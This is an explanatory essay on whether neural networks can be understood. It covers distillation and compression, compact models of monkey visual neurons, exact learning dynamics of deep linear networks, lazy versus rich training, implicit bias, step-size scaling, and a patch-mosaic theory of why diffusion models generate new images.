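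Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton tried to make a network for handwritten digits easier to understand by distilling it into a soft decision tree. In an ordinary decision tree, the answer to each question determines the next question. In a soft tree, each branching point computes a weighted sum of all the pixels and converts it into a probability of going left or right. A tree with eight levels of branching sends an image through only eight decisions, but each decision combines 784 pixels. The tree's 255 branching points contain about 200,000 weights in total. Lillicrap and Kording cite this work as evidence that even networks for digits are hard to compress into a form that people can read.

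Intrinsic dimension goes further in shortening the description and makes it even less readable. Chunyuan Li and colleagues, whose work Lillicrap and Kording also cite, trained networks without letting each weight change independently:

w = w₀ + Pz

Here w is the list of weights, w₀ is the random starting list, P is a fixed random matrix, and z is a much shorter list of numbers. Training adjusts only z. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest length of z at which the network reaches about 90% of its usual performance. For a digit classifier with 199,210 weights, it was about 750. Since a seed can regenerate both w₀ and P, those 750 numbers are almost a complete description of the network. But each of them changes every weight by a small random amount, so none has a meaning of its own, whereas the original weights at least belong to identifiable connections.

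A short account can also reproduce a network's answers through different intermediate steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, in which the explanation and the network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, in which the intermediate steps match as well. A distilled student is trained only to match its teacher's outputs, so even someone who could read the student completely would still need to check whether the teacher worked the same way.

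### Accounts that leave things out

Lillicrap and Kording mostly reject descriptions that trade accuracy for brevity. They argue that a heavily compressed system tends to perform badly in a complex domain, so it hasn't really avoided the complexity. Judging by performance is reasonable for a replacement network but strange for an explanation. The engineers' short account of the MOS 6502 chip is a good explanation of the chip, even though nobody could play Donkey Kong using it, because it leaves out the game's program.

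People also understand many things too large to hold in mind at once. A country's laws fill shelves, but a lawyer can look up the relevant part and reason about it. A long description of a network might be useful in the same way if its entries were reliable and people could find the ones they needed.

Researchers already have some entries of this kind, such as the 200 or so units that Arora and colleagues found for making a verb agree with its subject. They have also worked out almost completely how one small network operates, but it does modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, and that task has a short mathematical solution. A language model has many other behaviours, and nobody knows how many entries they would need or how much the entries would overlap. The list may well have a long tail like the one Lillicrap and Kording describe for Go, where each new entry explains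 a little more but the list is never complete.

Some of the difficulty also comes from superposition rather than from how much a network stores. The features may be easy to describe once someone has separated them. Lillicrap and Kording's argument limits how short a complete account could be, but it doesn't show that existing descriptions are close to that limit.

### The comparison with a gas

Physicists face a similar problem and have solved it. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, far too many to track, but the ideal gas law needs only a few quantities:

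PV = nRT

In the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, P is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas, T the temperature and R a constant. Many neuroscientists hope for an equally useful description of the brain, at a level between single neurons and behaviour.

Lillicrap and Kording think the comparison is misleading. Molecules of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past collisions, whereas each neuron may be unique and its state can depend on events as far back as the animal's birth. They also argue that a mid-level model that could recognise objects would have to include what the brain has learned about them, so it would no longer be compact. They accept that a rough model of something simpler, such as eye movements, might be useful.

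Simon and colleagues agree that tracking individual parameters in a large network is "all but hopeless", but they draw the opposite conclusion from the comparison with a gas. The ideal gas law is exact only for an infinite number of particles, yet it describes ordinary amounts of gas well. They expect theories of infinitely large networks to be useful for the same reason. Researchers have already found simple laws for coarse statistics. Within one family of architectures, the loss on new data falls as a power law with more parameters, data or computing power. In a pure power law, each tenfold increase lowers the loss by the same percentage.

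So a system's averages can follow simple laws even when its parts are not identical, which weakens one of Lillicrap and Kording's reasons for rejecting the analogy. Their point about stored knowledge still holds. A scaling law predicts a model's average performance over a great deal of text, not whether the model has stored a particular fact, such as what balloons are made of. Two models with the same loss may have stored different facts. People often want to know why a network gave a particular answer, but hardly anyone wants to know what a particular molecule in a gas is doing. Simon and colleagues themselves say their theory would be too low-level to settle questions of meaning on its own.

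### Compact models of neurons in the monkey visual cortex

Experiments on the visual system provide the best evidence that compression can lead to a readable explanation. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (Lindsay, 2020) describes the usual approach. Researchers show the same images to a monkey and to a network trained to recognise objects, then look for a weighted sum of the activity of the network's units that predicts the response of a real neuron. This method predicts the responses of neurons in higher visual areas better than earlier methods did, but it explains the visual system using a network that nobody can read either.

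Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, asked whether such large models were necessary. They built a model with 60 million parameters to predict neurons in V4, a middle stage of the macaque visual system, and compressed it into models with 5,000 times fewer parameters and comparable accuracy. That leaves about 12,000 parameters for each neuron's model. (Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *AI, monkey brains, and the virtue of small thinking*, the press release, puts the reduction at about a thousandfold.)

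Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2023) explain the procedure in detail in *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, an earlier draft of the same work. They trained the large model on recordings from three monkeys, which between them saw about 78,000 different images. They ran 12 million more images through it and used its predictions to train a much smaller network for each neuron, a method called distillation. They then removed filters that contributed little, retrained the small network and repeated the process until accuracy began to fall. A filter is a small grid of weights that the network applies at every position in an image. The large model had about 150,000 filters, and a typical compact model had 164.

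The researchers measured accuracy as the share of a neuron's variation across images that a model predicted, after correcting for random variation between repeats. The median was 0.60 for the large model, 0.55 for the compact models and 0.45 for the best standard image network. The small network reached only 0.11 when trained directly on the recordings, so the researchers had to build the large model first to find an accurate compact one.

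They also tested the compact models on new recordings. Images designed to excite a particular model made the corresponding neuron fire about 2.5 times as strongly as an ordinary image did. In a stricter test, they altered ordinary photographs so slightly that the versions looked almost the same. Changes meant to raise a neuron's response increased it by 84% on average, and changes meant to lower it reduced it by 33%. The models wrongly predicted that artificial images would excite the neurons more than the best natural photographs, when the two kinds worked about equally well.

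One compact model responded most strongly to three or four small dots. It had no dot-shaped filter, though Cowley and colleagues had expected to find one. They removed filters one after another and found that only about 10 of the 54 in the third layer mattered much for dot size. Four of the most important each responded to a different curved corner of a dot, and two others responded negatively to large edges.

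The network adds up these responses at each position. With a small dot, the four corner responses fall in nearly the same place and produce a large total, while the edge filters contribute little. With a large dot, the corners are too far apart for their responses to overlap, and the long edges produce strong inhibition. A tiny dot excites the corner filters too weakly to produce a large total. A person can follow these steps and predict what would happen if one of the filters were missing, which is much more than a label such as "dot detector" allows.

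The compact models also had similar early filters. Most of the differences between neurons arose where the network combined many early filters into a few later ones. When the researchers made all the models share their first three layers, accuracy levelled off at about 50 filters per shared layer. Descriptions of different neurons could therefore have much in common. According to the 2026 paper, compression also worked in two other visual areas of the macaque. *Compression-enabled interpretability of voxelwise encoding models* reports that compressed networks predicted human brain scans better than uncompressed ones in parts of the visual cortex.

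These results count against the idea that the brain's representations are too complicated to describe. But the explanation of the dot detector covers only its preference for dots of a certain size, and many of its other filters remain unexplained. The compact model of a typical neuron also fails to capture about 45% of the neuron's predictable variation. And the explanation describes the model, which may make correct predictions through a different computation from the neuron's. Cowley and colleagues treat the corner and edge filters as a hypothesis about the real circuit, which researchers could test by tracing the neuron's inputs or interfering with them.

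The models predict how strongly individual V4 neurons responded while the monkeys looked at a central dot and images flashed up for a tenth of a second each. The models do not recognise objects or contain knowledge about them, such as what a balloon is. Lillicrap and Kording had already accepted that simple parts of the brain's work might have compact models. A single V4 neuron's responses are simpler than the size of earlier models suggested, but nobody has yet compressed the whole process of getting from an image to knowledge about the object in it.

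## What the learning rule explains

A training recipe, even a short one, explains a network only if someone can use it to predict what the network will learn. Nobody can do this in detail for a large network, but researchers have done it for a few simplified ones. Their results show how a learning rule affects what a network learns and in what order.

### A network with an exact solution

A deep linear network has several layers of weights but no nonlinear function between them. With two layers, its output is y = W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices. A single matrix, the product W₂W₁, gives the same output. The second layer therefore adds no new functions, but it does change how the network learns. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, calculated the whole course of training for such a network.

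The calculation starts from the correlations between the inputs and the desired outputs in the training data. Singular value decomposition splits the table of correlations into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the outputs, and its strength, s, measures how strongly the two patterns are correlated.

Saxe and colleagues made several assumptions. The inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally, and the steps of gradient descent are small enough to treat training as continuous. Each mode starts with its own direction in the hidden layer, so the modes do not interfere. Each mode then behaves like the earlier two-weight network. One weight, w₁, carries the input pattern into the hidden layer, and w₂ carries it on to the output pattern. The loss for the mode is ½(s − w₁w₂)², and gradient descent gives:

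τ dw₁/dt = w₂(s − w₁w₂)

τ dw₂/dt = w₁(s − w₁w₂)

Here t is training time, and τ is a constant that grows as the step size shrinks. The network's version of the mode has strength a = w₁w₂, which changes at the rate:

τ da/dt = (w₁² + w₂²)(s − a)

The last assumption is that the two weights start equal. They then stay equal, so w₁² and w₂² are both a, and the equation becomes:

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

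Biologists use the same equation for a population growing in a limited space. Growth is slow while a is small, speeds up as a rises, and stops when a reaches s. If a starts at a₀, the solution is:

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Suppose the data contain one mode with s = 4 and another with s = 1, and both start at 0.01:

| Training time | Strong mode (s = 4) | Weak mode (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
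| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5τ | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| 1τ | 3.53 | 0.07 |
| 1.5τ | 3.99 | 0.17 |
| 2τ | 4.00 | 0.36 |
| 3τ | 4.00 | 0.80 |
| 4τ | 4.00 | 0.97 |

The strong mode reaches half its final strength at 0.75τ and the weak one at 2.30τ. By the time the network has learned 88% of the strong mode, it has learned only 7% of the weak one. Smaller starting values make the learning look more sudden. If a₀ is one millionth, the strong mode takes 1.63τ to reach 10% of its final strength, up from 0.47τ, but it still takes only 0.55τ to go from 10% to 90%.

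A network with a single layer of weights doesn't learn one mode before the other. Its equation is τ da/dt = s − a, and both modes pass the halfway point at about 0.7τ. The order also disappears in a two-layer network if the learning rule trains only the second layer. With w₁ fixed at c, the equation becomes τ da/dt = c²(s − a), and every mode again grows at the same relative speed. The architecture, objective and data are unchanged, so the order must depend on the learning rule as well as the number of layers.

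The same equations explain the final weights in the earlier two-weight example. Small gradient steps change w₁² and w₂² at the same rate, so their difference stays at its starting value of 3² − 0.5² = 8.75. Training also had to bring w₁w₂ to 2.5. The only pair of positive numbers that satisfies both conditions is 0.81 and 3.07, and the weights after eleven steps of training were 0.81 and 3.06.

Ordinary networks start from random weights, which break the assumption that the modes do not interfere. Saxe and colleagues simulated linear networks with small random starting weights and found that the formula was still a good approximation. They also found that a network with nonlinear units followed much the same curves on the same task, but warned that this was "likely to be problem dependent".

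### Broad distinctions before fine ones

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, applied the solution to the question of why children generally learn broad categories before narrow ones. In their small example, the network receives one of four items (a canary, a salmon, an oak or a rose) and has to produce its properties.

In a version with seven properties, all four items grow, the two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). The strongest mode, with s = 2.65, represents what all the items share. The next, with s = 1.73, separates animals from plants. The last two, both with s = 1, separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose. The network therefore learns that animals differ from plants before it learns that birds differ from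 fish. Saxe and colleagues showed more generally that networks learn broad distinctions first when data has a tree-like structure, because these distinctions affect more of the data and so have larger s.

The theory also predicts temporary mistakes. The network's estimate that a salmon can fly is the sum of the modes' contributions. The shared mode and the animal mode each add 0.25 when fully learned, because one of the two animals flies. The mode that separates canary from salmon subtracts 0.5, but the network learns it later. Starting from 0.01, the estimate climbs to about 0.3 at 1.8τ and then falls back to zero. A single-layer network never makes this kind of mistake. Children sometimes hold false beliefs that nobody taught them, such as that worms have bones, and Saxe and colleagues suggest a similar cause. The resemblance is only qualitative and doesn't show that children learn by gradient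 descent.

The solution determines how far apart the canary and the salmon are in the hidden layer at each moment, but it leaves the individual hidden units undetermined because the whole arrangement can be rotated without changing the output. Two networks could therefore have completely different units and still learn the same distinctions at the same times, a similarity that the learning rule explains and a list of units would hide.

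According to the review *Neural networks* (2023), deep linear networks are also good models of some kinds of self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled data. This holds even when the learning rule does not follow the gradient of any loss.

### Lazy and rich training

A network can fit its training data while its weights hardly move. To see how, take the two-weight linear network again, but start both weights at 1. Subtract the starting output, so that the network begins at zero, and multiply the result by a fixed number α:

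a = α(w₁w₂ − 1)

If the loss is also divided by α², to keep the speed of training comparable, the equation for a mode of strength s is:

τ da/dt = 2(1 + a/α)(s − a)

With α = 100 and s = 4, each weight only has to rise from 1 to 1.02. The term a/α stays so small that the equation is close to τ da/dt = 2(s − a), and modes with s = 4 and s = 1 reach half strength at almost the same time. With α = 0.01, the weights in the strong mode have to grow to about 20. The term a/α dominates, so the equation has nearly the same form as in the deep linear network, and the strong mode reaches half strength in about a third of the time the weak mode takes. Researchers call training lazy in the first case and rich in the second. Here the two cases differ only in α, which multiplies the output.

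In a larger network, lazy training means that a linear approximation stays accurate throughout:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + Σ (w − w₀) × ∂f/∂w

The sum runs over all the weights, and w₀ stands for their starting values. The slopes ∂f/∂w act as a fixed set of features that the network had before it saw any data, and training only sets how much of each to use. In rich training the slopes change too, so the network can develop features suited to the task.

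The slopes also determine how learning from one example affects the answer to another. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, defined this influence as:

K(x, x′) = Σ ∂f(x)/∂w × ∂f(x′)/∂w

If the network's output for x′ is too high by e, one small step of gradient descent on that example changes the output for x by −(step size) × K(x, x′) × e. K is the neural tangent kernel, which normally changes as the weights change. Jacot and colleagues proved that it stays constant in the limit of infinitely wide layers if the starting weights are scaled in the usual way. With a squared-error loss, the network's error then splits into components that each shrink exponentially at a fixed rate.

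Lazy training can therefore have an order too, because some components of the error shrink faster than others. But the kernel and the inputs set those rates before training begins, and the desired outputs don't affect them. In the deep linear network, the order depended on how strongly the inputs and outputs were related.

In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) proved that almost any smooth model whose output starts at zero becomes lazy if its output scale α is large enough, even without great width. Over a fixed training time, the distance the weights travel shrinks in proportion to 1/α, and the gap between the weights and those of the linear approximation in proportion to 1/α².

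They then tested whether lazy training could explain the success of real image networks. Accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs dropped substantially as they raised α. In a further test with very wide networks, an 11-layer network reached 89.7% accuracy on new images with normal training and 61.7% in the lazy regime. A residual network, another common design, reached 91.0% and 56.7%. Even methods that use random features instead of learned ones had reached 84.2%.

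This is strong evidence that these networks depend on rich training, but the size of the gap overstates the value of learned features. The lazy 11-layer network classified only 61.0% of its training images correctly, so it also failed to fit the data. Chizat and colleagues attributed this to a technical problem with the linear approximation, and cited a specially designed lazy network that reached 77.4%.

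Simon and colleagues repeated a smaller experiment that shows the difference. They trained a network of 200 hidden units to imitate a network with three. With α = 0.1, the weights grew and gathered around the directions of the three target units, while with α = 30 they hardly moved, although the loss still fell. Infinitely wide networks can also learn features if their designers scale the last layer's contribution by 1/width rather than the 1/√width used in the lazy limit. Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning a finished language model is close to lazy, which would make sense if the model already has most of the features it needs.

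### Implicit bias

Many different weights often fit the training data equally well, and the learning rule affects which ones a network ends up with. For example, a linear unit trained on a single example, which pairs the inputs (1, 2) with the output 5, fits it perfectly with the weights (5, 0), (3, 1) or (1, 2). If the weights start at zero, every gradient step is a multiple of (1, 2), so training ends at (1, 2). This is the solution with the smallest sum of squares, even though the training objective does not include the size of the weights. Researchers call such a tendency an implicit bias.

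A similar but less obvious result holds for classification. Two classes are linearly separable if a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, can divide them. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that gradient descent on such data tends towards the maximum-margin line, which is the dividing line farthest from its nearest example.

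Suppose one class has examples at (1, 0) and (2, 3), and the other at their mirror images, (−1, 0) and (−2, −3). The network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and assigns the first class if the result is positive. Let m be this result for examples in the first class and its negative for examples in the second, so that m is positive whenever the answer is right. A common type of loss falls roughly as e^(−m). Once all the answers are right, doubling both weights always lowers the loss. The weights therefore grow without limit, and only their direction can converge.

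If the loss is half the sum of e^(−m) and both weights start at zero, the first step changes them equally. The dividing line is then at 45 degrees, with a margin of 0.71, and already classifies every example correctly. Because the loss falls exponentially with m, the far examples soon have a much smaller loss than the near ones. Almost all of the gradient then comes from (1, 0) and its mirror image, which increase only w₁. w₂ levels off near 0.68 while w₁ keeps growing with the logarithm of time, so the line slowly turns towards the vertical, where the margin is 1.

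The line turns very slowly. It is still 5.6 degrees from vertical after 1,000 units of training time, 2.8 degrees after a million, and 1.4 degrees after a trillion. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) reports that the general result has the same logarithmic rate and holds for any starting weights and any sufficiently small step size. Soudry and colleagues used this result to explain why further training can help even after a network makes no errors on its training data.

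*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats regression and classification as parallel cases. In each, many solutions fit the data, and the learning rule leads to the one with the smallest weights in regression and the one with the largest margin in classification.

The margin result also extends in part to nonlinear networks. Lyu and Li proved a version for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. According to *Position* (2026), they also found that margins on handwritten digits and CIFAR photographs kept growing after the networks had fitted the training data.

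### Whether networks favour simple functions

Implicit bias may help explain why large networks work on new data. A large network can memorise randomly assigned labels, so its architecture and objective alone do not rule out solutions that would be useless on new examples. Yet the same network usually generalises well when trained on real labels. Many researchers think this is because gradient descent favours simple functions.

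The evidence from nonlinear networks mostly concerns the order of learning. Simon and colleagues cite several studies in which such networks learned simpler functions before more complex ones, as the deep linear theory would suggest. Linear networks tend to learn a few strong modes first, and this tendency increases with smaller starting weights, more layers, noisier gradients and a penalty on large weights. Learning in this order could help a network generalise if real patterns produce strong modes and noise produces weak ones, because training could stop before the network learned the noise.

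However, the equation for a mode contains only its strength, so a network will learn a strong but accidental correlation in the training data before a weak one that reflects how the world works. Similarly, a preference for simple functions helps only when the simple function is correct.

Researchers have also not agreed on what "simple" means. It could mean small weights, a small circuit or a short program, as measured by the description length K. Simon and colleagues list the question among their open problems and say that precise answers exist only in very specific settings. Without a general definition, the idea that networks tend to learn simple functions fits the results of many experiments but yields few exact predictions about new ones.

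### Step sizes in large models

The clearest practical success is in choosing the step size, which engineers call the learning rate. Training wastes computing time if the step size is too small and becomes unstable if it is too large. Companies can't afford to try many values on their largest models, so they want to find the best one on a small model and reuse it.

A step size that works for a narrow network usually fails for a much wider one. Suppose a hidden unit has n inputs, each with an activation of about 1. The learning rules that developers use for language models change each weight by roughly the step size, in whichever direction lowers the loss. These changes tend to add up, so one step changes the unit's weighted sum by about n times the step size. With a step size of 0.001, the sum changes by 0.1 for a unit with 100 inputs but by 10 for a unit with 10,000. To keep the change at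 0.1, the wider network needs a step size of 0.00001.

Maximal update parameterisation, or µP, builds such corrections into the network. It writes the step size for each kind of weight as:

step size = η₀ × width^c

The theory gives the exponent c, which is −1 in the example above. It also scales the output layer so that the features keep changing at any network width. Developers only have to find η₀, which they can do on a small network. Yang and colleagues tested this with transformers of different widths trained on Wikipedia text. As the networks got wider, the best step size fell under the standard setup but stayed nearly constant under µP.

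This was a prediction about networks that nobody had yet trained, but the theory does not fully explain why it succeeded. The proofs apply to infinitely wide networks, while the width of real models is much smaller than the number of training examples. The method works only because the best settings stop changing at fairly modest widths, and researchers are still working out why.

Step size also affects where training ends up. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature c, the loss is about ½cw², where w is the position relative to the bottom, and each step of gradient descent multiplies w by (1 − step size × c). With a step size of 0.01 and a curvature of 150, the multiplier is −0.5, so w jumps from side to side but shrinks. At a curvature of 210, the multiplier is −1.1, and the jumps grow. The jumps shrink only if the curvature is below 2/(step size), which is 200 here.

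The two-weight network shows what can happen beyond that limit. Its original training, with a step size of 0.01, ended at weights of 0.81 and 3.06, where the curvature in the steepest direction is about 40. Training with a step size of 0.06 cannot settle there, because the curvature limit for that step size is 33. From the same starting weights, the larger steps make the output swing from 3 to 7.6, then to 1.3, 8.2 and 1.6, before the swings die down. The weights end at 1.09 and 2.29, where the curvature is 26. Both trained networks compute the same function, but the larger steps led to a flatter part of the loss.

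Cohen and colleagues found a related pattern in real networks. They trained three architectures on CIFAR-10 with gradient descent, using the whole training set at every step. For each step size, the curvature in the sharpest direction rose during training until it reached about 2/(step size), then hovered at or just above that value. In later work, they modelled the whole path of training as smooth gradient descent with an added penalty on curvature, and this model closely matched their experiments.

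These experiments used the full dataset for each step, whereas language models train on small random batches with more complicated learning rules. Simon and colleagues say that the theory does not yet fully cover those cases, and that nobody has a good quantitative explanation of why curvature rises or why flatter solutions sometimes generalise better.

### Learning mechanics and its critics

Simon and colleagues think these results are the beginning of a new science, which they named "learning mechanics" in April 2026. They want a mathematical theory that uses the training recipe and the data to predict measurable quantities, such as the loss, the curvature and overall properties of the hidden layers. Solvable models like deep linear networks would have the same role as simple pendulums in physics. They argue that the field has an unusual advantage because researchers know the exact equations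 of training and can measure every number in the network.

Critics doubt that the results so far justify the confidence. They say learning mechanics has mostly explained facts that experimenters already knew. They accept µP as an exception, but point out that engineers could have found the same rules by trial and error or from a simple model. Some also report that engineers who build large language models have found little use for academic theory.

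The complaint about known facts is largely fair, because no theory can yet reliably predict how quickly the loss will fall as a model grows, although experimenters have measured this many times. The point about µP is weaker, because the simple model that critics have in mind is a multi-layer linear network, which is the kind of model that proponents of learning mechanics recommend.

Critics also argue that learning mechanics is too narrow. It is not designed to identify the algorithm inside any particular trained model, so an auditor could not use it to check whether a model contains a dangerous algorithm. Critics conclude that even if the programme succeeds, it will explain only some aspects of deep learning and will fall short of the general theory promised in the paper's title.

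Simon and colleagues anticipated several objections in their paper. One is that decades of work have produced no theory. They reply that deep learning's practical success is recent, that experiments are now cheap and plentiful, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. They concede that explaining large language models from first principles will be "a heavy lift", but expect partial theories to be useful sooner, as µP has been.

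They compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of circuits and features to biology, and the study of a model's overall behaviour to psychology, and they think all three are necessary. Learning mechanics could help the study of circuits and features by testing its assumptions, such as that networks represent features as directions, and by explaining how circuits form during training. By giving each field a role, they answer the charge that the programme ignores what matters about a model, but they also concede that learning mechanics cannot identify a model's algorithm by itself.

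Other critics think that theorists should mainly be explaining the structure of the data. Simon and colleagues reply that the field needs a theory of data and a theory of learning. The deep linear network supports their view, because its equation predicts when each mode will be learned only if given the values of s. The learning rule cannot explain why the difference between animals and plants is stronger than the difference between birds and fish. In the example with four items, anyone can calculate those strengths from a short table of properties, but nobody has found a comparably simple description of ordinary text or photographs.

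## What the architecture explains

Gradient descent can change the connections in a network but cannot add new ones. If two connections share a weight, it has to change them together. The architecture sets these restrictions before the network sees any data, so they may explain part of what it learns.

### One image, two kinds of layer

Suppose a layer turns a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels, which is 1,024 numbers, into another grid of 1,024 units. In a fully connected layer, every unit has its own weight for every pixel. In a convolutional layer, each unit receives only a small patch, such as the 3 by 3 square around its own position, and all the units use the same nine weights. In a locally connected layer, each unit also receives only a small patch but has its own weights.

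| Layer | Weights for a greyscale image and one output grid | Weights for a colour image and 64 output grids |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1,048,576 | 201,326,592 |
| Locally connected, 3 × 3 patches | 9,216 | 1,769,472 |
| Convolutional, 3 × 3 patches | 9 | 1,728 |

Using small patches removes more than 99% of the weights, and sharing divides the rest by 1,024.

The shared weights work as a pattern detector. Suppose each row of the 3 by 3 grid contains −1, 0 and 1, and the image is black (0) on the left and white (1) on the right. Units whose patches straddle the boundary output 3, and the others, away from the image's border, output zero. If the boundary moves ten pixels to the right, the same outputs appear ten pixels further right. This property is called translation equivariance:

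layer(shifted image) = shifted layer(image)

Sharing also affects learning. If zₚ is the weighted sum at position p, the gradient for a shared weight adds up contributions from every position:

∂L/∂w = Σ ∂L/∂zₚ × (the pixel that w multiplies at position p)

A convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position, so an edge in one corner of a training image improves the edge detector everywhere. A fully connected layer would have to learn about edges separately in each place.

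A fully connected layer can compute anything that a convolutional layer can, because training could in principle set its million weights to zeros and repeated copies of a filter's nine values. Convolution rules out most of the functions a fully connected layer can compute, on the assumption that nearby pixels are the most closely related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. The second assumption works well for holiday photographs, where a dog could be anywhere, but less well for passport photographs, where the eyes are always in the same place.

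Lindsay traces the idea to biology. In the mid-twentieth century, Hubel and Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to a bar at one angle in one place, and others that respond to the same angle in several nearby places. Kunihiko Fukushima's 1980 network, the Neocognitron, imitated the first kind by applying one grid of weights at every location and the second by combining the results from several locations. Modern networks often combine results by pooling, which keeps only the largest output in each small area.

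### A theory of images from diffusion models

The strongest case for explaining a network by its architecture comes from diffusion models, which generate images. Developers add random noise to training images and train a network, the denoiser, to recover the originals. To make a new image, they start from pure noise and use the denoiser to remove it a little at a time.

The objective is the squared error of the recovered image, and the ideal denoiser for a given training set has an exact formula. Suppose a noisy image is y = ax + sη, where x is a training image, η is random noise, a is how much of the image remains and s is the strength of the noise. The best estimate of the original is a weighted average of all the training images:

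x̂ = Σ wᵢxᵢ

wᵢ ∝ exp(−|y − axᵢ|² / 2s²)

Each weight wᵢ is the probability that y came from training image i. Suppose there are two training images, with squared distances of 10 and 12 in the formula. When s² is 10, the weights are about 52% and 48%, so the estimate is a blend. When s² is 0.1, the nearer image gets more than 99.99%. Moving towards the nearer image raises its weight further, so the process ends at an exact copy of that image.

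A diffusion model that achieved its training objective perfectly could only reproduce its training images, but real diffusion models routinely produce new ones. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) concluded that models must produce new images because they fail to reach this objective. They proposed that convolution causes the failure, and derived the best denoiser that obeys convolution's restrictions.

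The first restriction is locality, which means that the estimate for pixel p can depend only on the patch of y around p. The best estimate becomes:

x̂(p) = Σ wᵢ(p)xᵢ(p)

The weights have the same form as before, but compare only the patches around p. Each pixel now has its own set of weights, so one corner of the image can move towards one training image while the opposite corner moves towards another. The second restriction is equivariance, which stops the denoiser from using a patch's location. The sum then runs over patches from every position in every training image. (Equivariance without locality would produce only shifted copies.)

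Image borders complicate this. Most convolutional networks surround the image with zeros, so a patch that contains any of them must be near an edge. Kamb and Ganguli's formula compares such a patch only with training patches at the same edge.

Kamb and Ganguli also proved that, if the process settles, every pixel in the finished image equals the central pixel of the training patch that best matches its surroundings. Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and 3 by 3 patches. Any arrangement of black and white is possible as long as each pixel has the majority colour of the patch centred on it. Vertical stripes two pixels wide are possible because six of the nine pixels in each patch match the centre, but stripes one pixel wide are not, because only three match. Two training images can therefore produce an enormous number of new ones, which they call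 patch mosaics.

### How well the theory predicted real networks

The formula needs no training, but it needs a patch size for each noise level. Kamb and Ganguli took these sizes from the trained networks, where the relevant area shrank from large at the start of generation to less than about five pixels across near the end. Locality and equivariance alone therefore don't produce the images, since the patch sizes come from the networks that the theory is meant to explain.

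They then gave the formula and the trained networks the same starting noise and compared the results image by image. The networks were ResNets, which stack convolutions with shortcuts between layers, and U-Nets, which shrink the image in stages and then enlarge it again. The training images were handwritten digits, clothes, CIFAR-10 photographs and celebrity faces from the CelebA collection, at 32 by 32 pixels. The median r², the share of variation in pixel values that the prediction accounts for, was between 0.89 and 0.96 for the best version of the theory in each case.

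The formula also reproduced the networks' mistakes. Networks trained on images of clothes generated trousers with three legs, tops with three arms and shoes with two toes, and the theory often predicted the same errors from the same starting noise. The theory also explains why these errors occur. Late in generation, the patches are so small that the pixels in one trouser leg change regardless of how many legs are elsewhere in the image.

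A further test used circular padding, which joins opposite edges of the image instead of adding zeros, so the network had no border from which to infer location. For handwritten digits, the theory predicted images that looked more like texture and less like separate digits, and the trained networks produced such images.

The equivariant formula did less well for U-Nets trained on faces. A version that kept locality but compared only patches from the same location predicted their outputs better. Kamb and Ganguli attribute this to the fact that each output of their U-Net can depend on the whole image, including its borders, so the network can use the borders to locate each pixel. Each output of their ResNet depends on at most a 17 by 17 square, which doesn't reach the border from the middle of the image.

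The theory also did less well for a U-Net with attention layers, which connect distant parts of an image. The median r² on CIFAR-10 was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the formula that copies training images. The network often seemed to turn the predicted mosaic into a recognisable object, for instance by sharpening a foreground shape and smoothing the background. The theory does not explain how it does this.

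*An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli, 2026) later explained why the patches have to shrink. A patch leads to copying if it carries enough information to single out one training image. With 50,000 images, that takes about log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits. Early in generation, noise hides most of the information in a large patch, but as the noise clears, the patch has to shrink to stay below that limit.

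The local formula also predicted the outputs of diffusion transformers and U-Nets with attention, but only early in training. Agreement peaked at an r² of about 0.9 after 10 to 30 passes through the data, then slowly declined. This extends the theory to more architectures, but it weakens the claim that convolution is the cause, because attention doesn't restrict a transformer to nearby pixels.

Like a training recipe, the theory is compact only if the training data is already available, because its full sum runs over every patch in that data. For CIFAR-10, that is 50,000 images with 1,024 positions each, or about 51 million patches.

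### What attention allows

In a language model, an attention head can draw on any earlier token but not on later ones. It has the same weights at every position, as a convolutional layer does, so a transformer trained on short texts will also run on longer ones. Its accuracy on longer texts depends on the procedure it has learned.

The proportions in a head always sum to one, which makes some procedures unreliable on longer inputs. Suppose a head gives one important token a score that is 5 higher than every other token's. With n tokens, its share of the attention is:

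e⁵ / (e⁵ + n − 1)

That is 94% for 10 tokens, 60% for 100 and 13% for 1,000, so a procedure that needs exactly one token gets a more blurred version of it as the number of tokens grows.

An attention head that attends equally to every digit in a string of n ones and zeros computes the proportion of ones. This is enough to tell which digit is in the majority in a string of any length. It is much less useful for computing parity (whether the number of ones is odd), because changing any digit reverses the answer but moves the average by only 1/n. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) set a transformer's weights by hand so that it computes parity at any length, but training on short strings does not usually produce such weights.

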